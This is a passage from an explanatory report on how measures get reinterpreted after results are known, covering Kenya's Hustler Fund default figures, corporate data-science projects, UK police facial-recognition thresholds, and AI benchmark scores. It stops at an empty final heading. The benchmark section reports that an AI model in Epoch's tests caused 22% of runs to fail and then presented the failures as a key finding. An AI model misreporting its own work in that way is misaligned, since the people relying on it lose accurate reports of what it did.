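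Still, the 68.3% may not be far off for the people who borrowed at the launch. In May 2025 Susan Mang'eni, the senior civil servant responsible for the Fund, told MPs that about 10 million people had borrowed about 500 shillings each in November and December 2022 and never repaid, according to Nation's *Auditor-General questions plan to write off Sh6bn Hustler Fund debts*. About 16.6 million customers had signed up by 19 December. This suggests roughly 60% of the first borrowers never repaid, although more people joined later that month and some who signed up may not have borrowed. Most of the people the Commission called defaulters probably did default, even though it called them that too early.

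### Why the 15% keeps falling

The annual accounts let us calculate Tanui's measure for an earlier date. By June 2025 the Fund had lent KSh 72.3 billion since its launch, and KSh 13.6 billion of that (18.8%) was unpaid. By March 2026 it had lent KSh 83 billion, and KSh 12.5 billion (15.1%) was unpaid.

If the unpaid amount had stayed at KSh 13.6 billion, the rate would still have fallen to 16.4%, because the Fund had lent another KSh 10.7 billion. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from the larger denominator. The rest may reflect real repayment, since KSh 1.1 billion less was outstanding and Tanui said that people who had initially decided not to pay were now paying. But the March figures are rounded numbers from a committee hearing, and closing accounts that still have money owing could also lower the unpaid amount.

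The unpaid share will probably keep falling. The Fund lends about KSh 50 million a day, and Capital FM's *Hustler Fund disbursements hit Sh90bn as repeat borrowing, savings rise* (2026) put total lending at KSh 90 billion by July. If customers repay every new loan and none of the old ones, the unpaid share will reach 10% a little over two years after March 2026.

In December 2024 the Fund also introduced the Bridge Loan for people with a good repayment record, and by June 2025 this made up 30% of the year's lending. The Fund's chairman wrote that strong repayment on these loans underscored "the effectiveness of our data-driven credit rating model". But the loans went to proven repeat customers, so their repayment is weak evidence that the model can pick good borrowers among new applicants.

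The 2024/25 accounts contain a clearer case of a changed measure, in which a running total replaced an annual figure. The Fund restated the previous year's lending from KSh 22.3 billion to KSh 54.4 billion, and attributed the change in a note to transactions missing from the original figure. But KSh 54.4 billion is roughly what the Fund had lent since its launch. Subtracting it from the next figure in the same series, KSh 72.3 billion, gives KSh 17.9 billion, which matches lending for 2024/25 in the cash-flow statement to the shilling.

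The chairman's statement also uses running totals, which can't go down for loans, and reports that disbursements "increased by 33.4%". Lending during the year fell by 19%, from KSh 22.3 billion to KSh 17.9 billion. The accounts show that what the line counts has changed, but not whether anyone changed it to make the results look better. It could be a bookkeeping mistake.

### "National PAR <15%"

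The Fund lists portfolio at risk among its measures of success and reports a national figure of under 15% for 2024/25. It doesn't say how late a loan has to be to count as at risk.

This figure is hard to reconcile with the accounts in the same document. A note on the age of the debts shows none less than a year old. If that were right, nearly all the 14-day loans on the books would be overdue, and the portfolio at risk (PAR) would be close to 100%. Whoever wrote "PAR" may have been dividing by all the money ever lent, as Tanui did later, but that would have given 18.8% in June 2025. Beside the national figure, the Fund chose to highlight Nyeri County's repayment rate of 84.6%, which would leave 15.4% unpaid there.

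The note on the age of the debts isn't reliable either. It puts 99% of the balance at one to two years old and 1% at two to three years old. In both 2024 and 2025, the smaller amount is 1% of the total to the nearest shilling. It looks as if somebody split the total by a fixed percentage instead of sorting the loans by age. The split also contradicts Mang'eni, who said that between KSh 5 billion and KSh 6.3 billion owed by people who borrowed at the launch was at risk. Those loans were two and a half years old by June 2025, but the note has only KSh 0.15 billion in that age group.

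### What the auditor found

The Auditor-General gave the 2024/25 accounts a qualified opinion, meaning they were fair except for certain listed problems. One was that the Auditor-General could not confirm whether the Fund would recover its KSh 15.2 billion of receivables, and said KSh 13.2 billion of this, or 87%, had been outstanding for more than a year.

Part of the rise from 64% to 87% in a year may come from how the share was calculated. The KSh 13.2 billion equals the total in the Fund's restated accounts for June 2024, so the Office seems to have assumed that everything owed then was still unpaid a year later. Some of it must have been new 14-day loans that customers repaid in July 2024, so the true share was probably below 87%. The same assumption applied a year earlier gives about 77% for June 2024, not 64%.

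The auditor either missed or ignored the "PAR <15%" figure. It appears in the front part of the annual report, which the audit opinion doesn't cover. The auditor was still supposed to read that part for material inconsistencies with the accounts, and wrote that it had "nothing to report".

The audit did find 386,735 Safaricom loan accounts marked as closed although the borrowers still owed principal. They owed a total of KSh 377.5 million, an average of 976 shillings per account. Management gave the auditor no evidence to justify the closures. The Fund's regulations require full repayment, so the auditor concluded that management had broken the law.

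The auditor had raised the same problem the year before. The Fund replied then that borrowers had repaid all the loans and that the discrepancy was a "data extraction issue". That is possible, since the Fund has no loan-management system and relies on the phone companies for its records. The same audit found that the Fund cannot check whether those records are complete or accurate. But the matter was still unresolved in the latest report.

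Closing an unpaid account can lower the default rate if the debt drops out of the calculation. The effect here would be small. Even if the unpaid total left out all KSh 377.5 million, including it would raise the June 2025 figure only from 18.8% to 19.3%. The closures matter more as evidence that the records can change without a documented reason.

### The KSh 6 billion write-off

A write-off removes a debt that the lender no longer expects to collect. In May 2025 Mang'eni told MPs that the government would consider writing off about KSh 6 billion owed by people who "borrowed and vanished". She said the government had not reached that stage because it was still trying to trace them.

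Such a write-off would have a large effect on the 64%. In June 2024 borrowers owed the Fund about KSh 13.57 billion, of which KSh 8.74 billion was more than a year old. The launch loans all fall in the older group, so the KSh 6 billion comes off both amounts:

(8.74 − 6) / (13.57 − 6) = 2.74 / 7.57 = 36%

The overdue share falls from 64% to 36% even though no one repays anything. Subtracting KSh 6 billion from the unpaid money in March 2026 would similarly cut Tanui's 15% to about 8%. The number of people who borrowed at the launch and never repaid would stay the same.

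A write-off may still be the right choice, because keeping uncollectable loans on the books indefinitely also distorts the figures, as the lender with 1% losses shows. The Fund's accounts include no allowance for bad loans, and it reported a surplus of KSh 238 million for 2024/25. A realistic allowance for the launch loans would have turned that surplus into a loss of several billion shillings. If the overdue share falls after a write-off, readers need to know how much the Fund wrote off.

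The Auditor-General, Nancy Gathungu, questioned the plan, asking whether the government had a list of the borrowers and the amounts, and whether it could prove that the borrowers were untraceable or unable to pay.

The accounts to June 2025 show no write-off, and in 2026 the Fund was still trying to collect. In March MPs gave it 14 days to provide details of every borrower. Tanui described a plan that started with reminders and phone calls, then moved to a collection agency and finally legal action. The MPs also heard that a strategy was being prepared to offer limited-time incentives to borrowers who settle their whole balance. If these include discounts, some borrowers will clear their debts for less than they owe. The government department responsible also requested KSh 300 million for awareness work to get defaulters to pay, according to Ole Tenges (2026), in *Gov't to spend Ksh.300M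 on 'awareness and sensitization'*.

In July the Fund began accepting Safaricom loyalty points as repayment. Borrowers repaid KSh 3 million this way in the first week, as Gakii reported in *Borrowers can now repay Hustler Fund loans using bonga points* (2026). At that rate it would take 80 years to recover KSh 12.5 billion.

### Policy or business

Tanui told MPs that no money had been lost, because borrowers had different repayment periods. That might explain why some recent loans were unpaid, but not why 14-day loans were still unpaid after more than a year.

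Mang'eni made a different argument in a live audio discussion on X, which Mwesigwa heard in the week the Commission published its report. She called the Fund "a policy intervention to address the market failures in credit access". On this view, a high default rate is an accepted consequence of lending to people whom banks turn away. The telecoms platform manager described the same attitude among the businesses involved, saying they saw the Fund "as a political promise, not as a business decision".

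This was partly a renegotiation, with officials changing the test after the Fund had failed it. But the regulations that set up the Fund in 2022 already listed wider access to credit as an objective, so Mang'eni did not invent that goal in response to the defaults. The regulations also called for commercially viable products, and the Fund's stated aims include a "sustainable revolving fund model" in which it lends repayments out again. By Tanui's own account, nine-tenths of the Treasury's money had stopped revolving. Reaching people whom banks exclude can count as success in widening access, but it does not excuse that failure.

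Mang'eni also told listeners that although the Fund had 26 million borrowers, she was focusing on the 5 million who were paying "really well". This publicly changed the denominator by leaving out four-fifths of the borrowers, including everyone who defaulted.

President Ruto has used another measure, saying the Fund had helped about 2 million Kenyans get off the credit bureaus' blacklist, as Kamau reported in *Ruto* (2026). This would be a real benefit, but it is a poor test of the Fund's lending. If the Fund still doesn't report its own defaulters to the bureaus, any number of borrowers could default on its loans without being added to the blacklist.

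In November 2026 Ruto announced another KSh 5 billion for the Fund and loans of up to KSh 150,000 for 4.5 million regular borrowers, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). If these borrowers repay, the unpaid share of lending will fall faster, even if the people who defaulted in 2022 repay nothing.

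## Do other organisations bend the measures of their scoring systems?

Mwesigwa interviewed people in Nairobi after they already knew their results, so he could not watch anyone change their mind about a figure. Samir Passi could. For six months in 2017 Passi worked as a data scientist at a large US internet company that owned more than 100 businesses. Passi and Jackson (2018), in *Trust in Data Science*, call the company DeepNetwork and describe two of its projects, drawing on Passi's notes from meetings and more than 50 interviews. (Jackson also co-wrote the Nairobi study, so the two studies are not fully independent.)

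### Predicting which customers will leave

One DeepNetwork subsidiary sold customer-management services to thousands of businesses, such as dentists and vets, and wanted to know which of them were about to cancel. Two data scientists had each built a model. About 20% of the customers flagged by one model left, compared with about 30% for the other. The team called this figure accuracy, but it is usually called precision, and it leaves out customers who cancel without being flagged.

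The director of data science was disappointed in both models. A business analyst at the subsidiary had expected 80% or 90%. The figures never improved, but the data science team's disappointment faded. Its members argued that people cancel for reasons no dataset contains, such as an order from their boss, and that a few correct predictions were better than none. They also stopped labelling each customer as likely or unlikely to leave, and instead ranked customers by probability of leaving. The director said this would "deemphasize the 30%".

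A ranked list is more useful to a company that has time to call only 100 customers, but it doesn't make the predictions more accurate, and "better than none" is too easy a test. A fairer test is whether the model beats picking customers at random. A list that is right 30% of the time is six times as accurate as random picks if 5% of customers leave, but only 1.2 times as accurate if 25% leave. Passi and Jackson don't report what share left.

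When the team presented its results, the subsidiary's analysts called them useful within minutes. Performance figures came up once in an hour. A list of the customer characteristics that mattered most to the models persuaded the analysts, because it matched what they already believed. When one characteristic they expected was missing from the top ten, the project manager said the company might already be handling that factor well, which would make it less important. So the mismatch didn't count against the models, even though the matches had counted in their favour.

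The subsidiary's chief technology officer wanted something else from the models, which was to catch everyone who might leave, even if staff also had to contact many customers who would have stayed. The officer's example was a list of 2,700 customers that included all 500 likely to leave. The data scientists had instead tuned their models to avoid flagging customers who would stay. To see how far apart these aims are, suppose there are 10,000 customers and 500 of them leave:

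| | The officer's list | A cautious list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers flagged | 2,700 | 100 |
| Flagged customers who leave | 500 | 30 |
| Precision (the team's "accuracy") | 18.5% | 30% |
| Share of leavers caught | 100% | 6% |
| Share of stayers not flagged | 77% | 99% |

The officer said the first list would be "gold", yet it is less precise than either model that disappointed the director. So the team may have been right to care less about its accuracy figure. The study doesn't report what share of leavers the models identified, which is what the officer wanted to know.

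Passi and Jackson also noticed that, across the company's projects, people broke disappointing numbers down into their parts but often took good numbers at face value. Each reinterpretation may have been reasonable, but if only the bad results get a second look, the verdicts will be too favourable on the whole. The study does not report how often this happened.

### Deleting the difficult cases

A second subsidiary sold lenders and car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted car loans. It wanted to predict which applicants these customers would finance. Lenders have different requirements, so a data scientist whom the study calls Max first tried to match applicants to suitable lenders.

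Credit scores seemed likely to help, but the company had them for only about 100,000 of its million applicants. They also came as ranges, which differed between suppliers. The company's analysts believed that applicants with scores above 500 were very likely to get a loan. Max's task therefore became predicting whether an applicant's score was above 500.

This changed the definition of a correct prediction from "a lender would finance the applicant" to "the applicant's score is above 500". The original problem of matching applicants to lenders disappeared, since knowing that someone's score is above 500 doesn't show which lender would suit them.

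Many applicants were in the 476–525 range, so Max couldn't tell which side of 500 they were on. Everything he tried made the model less accurate, until he deleted those applicants from the data. After that, 76% of the applicants the model placed above 500 belonged there.

In practice, the company could not leave out applicants in the deleted range, because it didn't know most applicants' scores, which was why it needed the model. If 30% of the applicants whom the model places above 500 are really in that range, and the model is correct for 55% of them and 76% of the rest, it is correct for about 70% overall. Even the 76% is hard to judge. Passi and Jackson compare it with a 50% chance of guessing correctly, but if 70% of the remaining applicants had scores above 500, a model that put everyone above 500 would be right 70% of the time.

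Max had also wanted to delete the records of more than 50,000 applicants who earned over $5,000 a month. He suspected that these records were errors, because he didn't see why such people would need this kind of loan. Two senior colleagues stopped him, and one pointed out that someone with a good salary might have debts or a past bankruptcy.

The business team wasn't convinced by the 76%. It disliked the numbers and didn't understand how the model had produced them. It wouldn't even agree to a pilot test, so Max went back to work on the model.

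Passi and Jackson distinguish two ways of checking such work. In algorithmic witnessing, data scientists test a model technically, mostly by reproducing it and its results. In deliberative accountability, people with different expertise argue over whether the data, choices and results are good enough for the purpose. Someone who reran Max's code would get 76% again. To see the problem, they would have to ask why he left out the applicants closest to 500 and whether the company could leave them out in practice.

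In both projects the team changed its measure after seeing disappointing results. Neither model had reached a pilot test, so these were not renegotiations of a deployed system's metric, but a team with a deployed system can do the same. Outsiders know about the changes because Passi was there. The company documented its code well but recorded much less about choices like Max's.

### The police threshold that rose and fell

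UK police changed the settings of a system that was already in daily use. The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody. An officer can upload a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV, and software compares it with the stored faces. It gives each comparison a similarity score and returns the faces that score above a threshold. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). (The Home Office is the government department responsible for policing in England and Wales.)

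In September 2024 UK police chiefs learned that their facial recognition software was more likely to suggest wrong matches when the picture showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, revealed this in December 2025 from the council's own documents.

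Changing the threshold was an operating decision, because it changed which faces officers saw. The council also changed how it judged the setting, first raising the threshold because of the bias, then lowering it because of the number of leads. Unlike in Nairobi, documents record the change, the reason for it and its effect.

The test results are in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 images, mostly real custody photographs. The database held another picture of the same person in 3,513 searches. It held none in another 3,914, so any match in those searches was false.

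| Threshold | Correct match found | False match, everyone | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

A false match mainly threatens the person whose custody photograph comes up, because they could become a suspect. Most wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the uploaded photograph.

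How large the bias appears also depends on the threshold. The false-match rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women at 0.80, but only about five times as high at 0.70. A force that lowered its threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 could truthfully say that the ratio had shrunk, even though the rate for Black women had risen from 10% to 72%. The ratio of 100 is also imprecise, because the white women's rate of 0.1% has a standard error as large as the rate.

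The software was also biased at the highest threshold, 0.90, where it found the correct match for 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. The laboratory noted that the mix of people whose pictures the police upload can affect who comes up in searches more than the software's bias does.

### Were the lost leads any good?

The forces reasonably argued that a possible match is only a starting point for an investigation, and that a higher threshold could hide the right person as well as the wrong ones. But the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how often the right person was hidden, because these percentages are the share of searches that returned any face, right or wrong. With no threshold, the figure would be close to 100%.

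In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removed every false match and lost about 8% of the correct ones. If police searches worked the same way, most of the leads lost were false matches. However, the laboratory used good photographs. CCTV pictures are often blurred, which lowers the score of a correct match, so the police probably lost a larger share of correct matches than the laboratory did.

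On the other hand, the police database is about 100 times larger than the laboratory's, which gives each search many more chances to find a stranger with a similar face. If every comparison had the same independent chance of a false match, a false-match rate of 0.2% among 180,000 images would become about 19% among 19 million. Real comparisons aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but false-match rates are probably higher in the police database than in the laboratory's.

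To assess the forces' complaint properly, one would need to know how many searches led police to the right person before and after the threshold changed.

### What the Home Office said

The Home Office published the laboratory's report in December 2025 and said it had acted on the findings. It had bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and the police had reissued their training and guidance. It stressed that a trained user and an investigating officer have to review every possible match. Its summary doesn't mention that police chiefs had raised the threshold and then lowered it again.

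Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose the current threshold. But the Home Office wrote in its summary that, at the setting the police use, the software finds the correct match in over 99% of searches where there is one. The laboratory measured 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so the police were probably using about 0.80 or lower. At 0.80, one in ten searches for a Black woman who wasn't in the database returned somebody else. The Home Office described the bias as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances".

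The Home Office also said that the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". The old one could too, at least for false matches. The laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups at a threshold of 0.85, and no false matches at 0.90. The new algorithm may well be better, but it can't prevent the same problem if forces can choose a lower threshold when they want more leads.

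The bodies meant to oversee the police heard about the bias late. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, was in regular contact with the Home Office and the police but had learned of the bias only the week before, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025) complained on behalf of elected police commissioners that people had known of the failures "for some time" without telling the communities affected. They added that the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design".

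As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. In January 2026, police wrongly arrested an Asian man in a case that involved retrospective face search, according to POST, the UK parliament's science and technology office.

The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators hadn't known that a match was intelligence and not evidence, and that some had acted on possible matches without enough further checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The human checks that were supposed to compensate for the bias didn't always happen, which weakens the Home Office's main defence. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

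CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face-comparison software, also attributes to the inspectors a finding that police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. That is about 24,300 searches a month, close to the 25,000 that the Home Office gives for the national database. If these were the same kind of search, the 74% suggests that the higher threshold had not been restored, since only 14% of searches had returned a possible match at that setting. It doesn't prove that the police had lowered the threshold further, because the pictures they uploaded may also have changed.

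The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out the government's plan for a law on police use of biometrics, with a new independent body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. That body could require forces to disclose their thresholds, though the outline of the plan doesn't include such a requirement.

### Ten false alerts

Police also use live facial recognition, in which cameras scan people in public places and alert officers when a face resembles someone on a watchlist. In 2024–25 the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, had 2,077 alerts at a threshold of 0.6. POST reports that 2,067 were true, which leaves 10 false alerts. It gives the false-positive rate as 0.0003%.

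That rate uses the number of faces scanned as its denominator. Dividing the false alerts by all alerts gives a very different figure:

10 / 2,077 = 0.5%

The second figure is about 1,600 times the first. POST doesn't give the number of faces the force scanned, but 10 false alerts at a rate of 0.0003% imply about 3.3 million. So a person walking past the cameras had roughly a 1 in 330,000 chance of setting off a false alert, while an officer responding to an alert had about a 1 in 208 chance of approaching the wrong person. Both figures are useful, but the second is a better guide to how far officers should trust an alert.

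One rate can also change while the other stays the same. Suppose the force scans the same number of people in places where wanted people are only a tenth as common. It would get about 207 true alerts and still about 10 false ones. The rate of false alerts per face scanned would stay at 0.0003%, but the share of alerts that are false would rise from 0.5% to 4.6%.

Comparisons between police forces also depend on the denominator. In a five-month trial, police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces, made 122 arrests and had nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny. Their rate of false alerts per face scanned was about twice London's. The gap was wider relative to arrests, with seven false alerts for every 100 arrests in Western Australia and one in London, where alerts led to 962 arrests. Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, disputes how the Western Australian police calculated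 their error rate.

None of these figures includes the wanted people whom the cameras missed. The same omission would matter more in a hospital that uses software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose 70 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the software raises alarms for 200 patients, 50 of whom have it. Nurses complain about the false alarms, so the hospital raises the threshold for an alarm. The software now raises 60 alarms, 30 of them correct. The share of correct alarms has doubled from 25% to 50%, but the number of missed sepsis cases has also doubled, from 20 to 40. If the hospital reported only the first change, its software would appear to have improved.

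## Are benchmark scores reinterpreted when general-purpose AI models are put to work?

A lender can test how well a credit score works on its own borrowers, but a company that uses a general-purpose AI model usually starts with the benchmark scores the developer announced with the model. Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of grading the results. The company then has to work out what those scores mean for its own uses of the model, such as writing code, answering customers or drafting reports.

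### How a benchmark score is made

A score of 60% means that a grader accepted a model's answers on 60% of the tasks when the model ran inside particular software. Several people can change the model, the software, the grader or the tasks.

| Part | What it settles | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | What the model has to do | The benchmark's maker; developers also choose which benchmarks to publish, and customers can use tasks of their own |
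| Answer key | Which answers are right | The benchmark's maker |
| Grader | Whether a program, a person or another AI model accepts the answer | Whoever runs the test |
| Attempts | How many tries the model gets, and which ones count | Whoever runs the test |
| Surrounding software | The model's tools, instructions and limits | Developers, customers, and vendors who build products on the model |

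A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets and how many must succeed. Suppose two models each solve 60% of tasks on an average attempt. One solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time, while the other has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt. If both get four attempts per task and one success is enough, the first model scores 60% and the second 97%. If all four attempts must succeed, the first still scores 60% but the second scores 13%.

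Mercor (2026) reports two figures for APEX-Agents 1.1, its benchmark of professional tasks: the share of tasks a model solved in all four attempts and the share it solved at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 56.3% of the tasks in all four attempts, more than any other model, but some comparable models solved more tasks at least once. Mercor had also rewritten the tasks to make them clearer, which raised scores overall.

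Changing the software around a model can raise its benchmark score even if the model stays the same. In February 2026 the research group Epoch AI upgraded the software, test environments and text limits it used for one coding benchmark, and the models did significantly better. The public change log in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records the date and a new version number, and the default graph now leaves out the older results. Epoch also excluded 16 of the 500 tasks, and calculated that this could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points.

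The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a freelance project at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The new models also had better surrounding software, so some of the improvement may have come from the software.

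### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in Epoch's change log, consists of problems that people reported in 12 open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, and a program runs tests to see whether the change works. A model that scores 60% would not necessarily fix 60% of the problems in a company's own software.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into such projects, to review 296 changes written by five models. The maintainers came from three of the projects and said whether they would merge each change, meaning accept it into the project. They also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had merged, and METR did not tell them which changes humans had written.

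The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes. METR treated this as a measure of how inconsistent reviewers are, and divided each model's approval rate by 0.68 to compensate. The models' approval rate was on average 24 points below their benchmark score after this adjustment, and 35 points below without it. These gaps imply that roughly 57% of the models' changes passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged roughly 22%, or 33% after the adjustment.

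The adjustment is reasonable, but it assumes that reviewers wrongly reject good AI changes as often as good human ones. METR published both the adjusted and unadjusted results, so readers can choose between them.

Reviewers rejected some changes only for poor style, but others failed to fix the problem or broke other code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after a review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of passing review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be different for current models.

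If a company replaced the automatic tests with its own reviewers, a model's score could therefore fall by half even though the model had not changed. The reviewers would probably grade better than the tests, but anyone who compared only the two scores would think the model had got worse.

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers stop relying on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had created. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes this to contamination, which happens when benchmark material gets into a model's training data and the model can partly remember the answers. OpenAI sells models, so it had a stake in changing how people interpreted the score. But it publicly gave a good reason. Contamination inflates scores, so a developer that wanted to look good would usually prefer to keep the benchmark, unless its rivals'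 scores were even more inflated.

Tests can also make scores too low. Programmers write them to check one solution, and OpenAI has pointed out elsewhere that such tests can reject other solutions that work. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked, so overly lenient tests seem to be the bigger problem in SWE-bench Verified.

### 65% of the requirements and none of the tasks

Epoch AI also tests whether models can do its own staff's jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model got about the same context as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

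In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Epoch graded AI models' work against the requirements it would apply to an employee. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one experiment, Astra set a text limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

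The same work scores 65% if Epoch counts the requirements met and 0% if it counts finished tasks. The two measures diverge even for a much better model. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only 35% of the time. A vendor could quote the 90% figure to a disappointed customer who is citing the 35%.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November, in which GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Again, no model met the employee standard on any task. The two models were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. A company that relied on the index would have considered them interchangeable, but Fable 5.2 was clearly more useful for Epoch's work.

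In October the reverse was true. Astra led Fable 169 to 166 on the index, but they were about level on Epoch's tasks. Index scores can also change. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an apparently earlier Epoch page by Lee, gives Astra 166 and Fable 164, probably because Epoch recalculated the index as new results came in.

The real-work figures are less precise than they look, because grading by hand limits the number of tasks. Suppose the November round had 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the average difference would be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points, so a gap of 17 points would probably be real, but its size would be very uncertain.

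The ranking differs on other tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, such as chip design and finance, and left out government and real estate. They criticise other benchmarks for choosing fields by share of the economy.

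This dispute is about what a benchmark should contain. It isn't renegotiation, because nobody involved is defending the results of a system they have deployed. Such disputes are common. Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed, and couldn't judge the other four for lack of information.

Epoch came closer to renegotiation when it removed a task from its own test. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task and now partly automates it. The removal makes sense for a test of what models still can't do, and Epoch announced it. But "no model passed any task" now partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. If the chart had stayed in as a twelfth task, the best model might have passed one in twelve.

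### Correcting a score and choosing one

Sometimes a score should change after people have seen it. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. They initially marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they checked with the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in each case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

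An auditor who saw only that the score rose after the first grading would have reason to be suspicious. But the correction is justified because the solution was incorrect, regardless of who benefits from the change, and other physicists can check the calculation.

People may look harder at answers marked wrong than at answers marked right, much as Passi and Jackson saw data scientists re-examine only their bad results. This does little harm here because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess, which makes an agent unlikely to match an incorrect solution by accident.

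Chandra and colleagues also made a more debatable change by accepting the agents' choice of conventions on two questions that had not fully specified them. This could raise an agent's score by at most two problems, or four percentage points. They identify both questions but don't report how many answers they had first marked wrong. If there were four, Astra's original score was 90%.

Selective reporting, by contrast, can mislead even when every published figure is correct, because other results are left out. Suppose a model has an independent 60% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. Its score will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the developer runs the test ten times and publishes only the best result, the expected published score is between 67% and 68%. A developer gets the same advantage by privately testing ten equally good versions of a model on a public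 leaderboard and then releasing the one that scored best.

Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once and warn that this makes their results uncertain. One model, GLM 5.3, solved 21 problems with web access and 26 without it. A developer could publish only the higher score.

Developers can also choose which benchmarks to cite. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 overall but lower on software engineering, with 164 to Fable's 167. OpenAI could therefore truthfully call its model better based on the overall score, and Anthropic could do the same based on software engineering.

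A third method is to compare scores from unequal tests. According to MindStudio, which sells AI products, OpenAI's launch chart for GPT-6 Astra gave it a score of 99.9% on a reasoning test. Astra was tested with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models on the chart were tested under less favourable conditions. MindStudio thought the adapter might be fair, since products like ChatGPT may work that way in normal use, but objected to the comparison. A vendor's blog is weak evidence, but the complaint would be easy to check if OpenAI published the settings for every score.

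### How product teams judge their own systems

A benchmark can't show whether a company's own chatbot works, so product teams need other measures. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on existing language models in fields including healthcare, law and education. One product transcribes clinical conversations, where an error could reverse a diagnosis. Another writes personalised maths stories for students, which have to be both engaging and educational.

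The teams' methods ranged from formal evaluation to "vibe checks", in which people try the product and form an impression. Many teams collected results they couldn't act on, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from their instructions, the documents the system looked up, or the model itself. This uncertainty also makes it easy to explain away a bad result, much as lenders in Nairobi could blame the credit bureau's data.

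van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks as a necessary response to systems that behave unpredictably. They have a point, because some qualities are hard to put into numbers. A team at Google wanted to know whether its AI-generated podcasts were entertaining, and found that neither yes-or-no ratings nor rating scales were adequate. But an impression leaves no pass mark behind. If a team is unhappy with its product in March and happy with it in June, an outsider can't tell whether the product improved or the team's standards fell.

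Large companies have similar problems. Van der Maden and colleagues summarise a study of Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Teams there spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, 46.5% reported choosing metrics ad hoc, and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms.

These studies suggest that many teams could change their measures without anyone noticing, but they don't establish how often teams do it. Both relied on what people said about their work, and the interviews by van der Maden and colleagues lasted an hour at most. Neither followed a team through a project, as Passi did at DeepNetwork. There is therefore little evidence of renegotiation inside teams that build products on language models.

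### Paid per resolution

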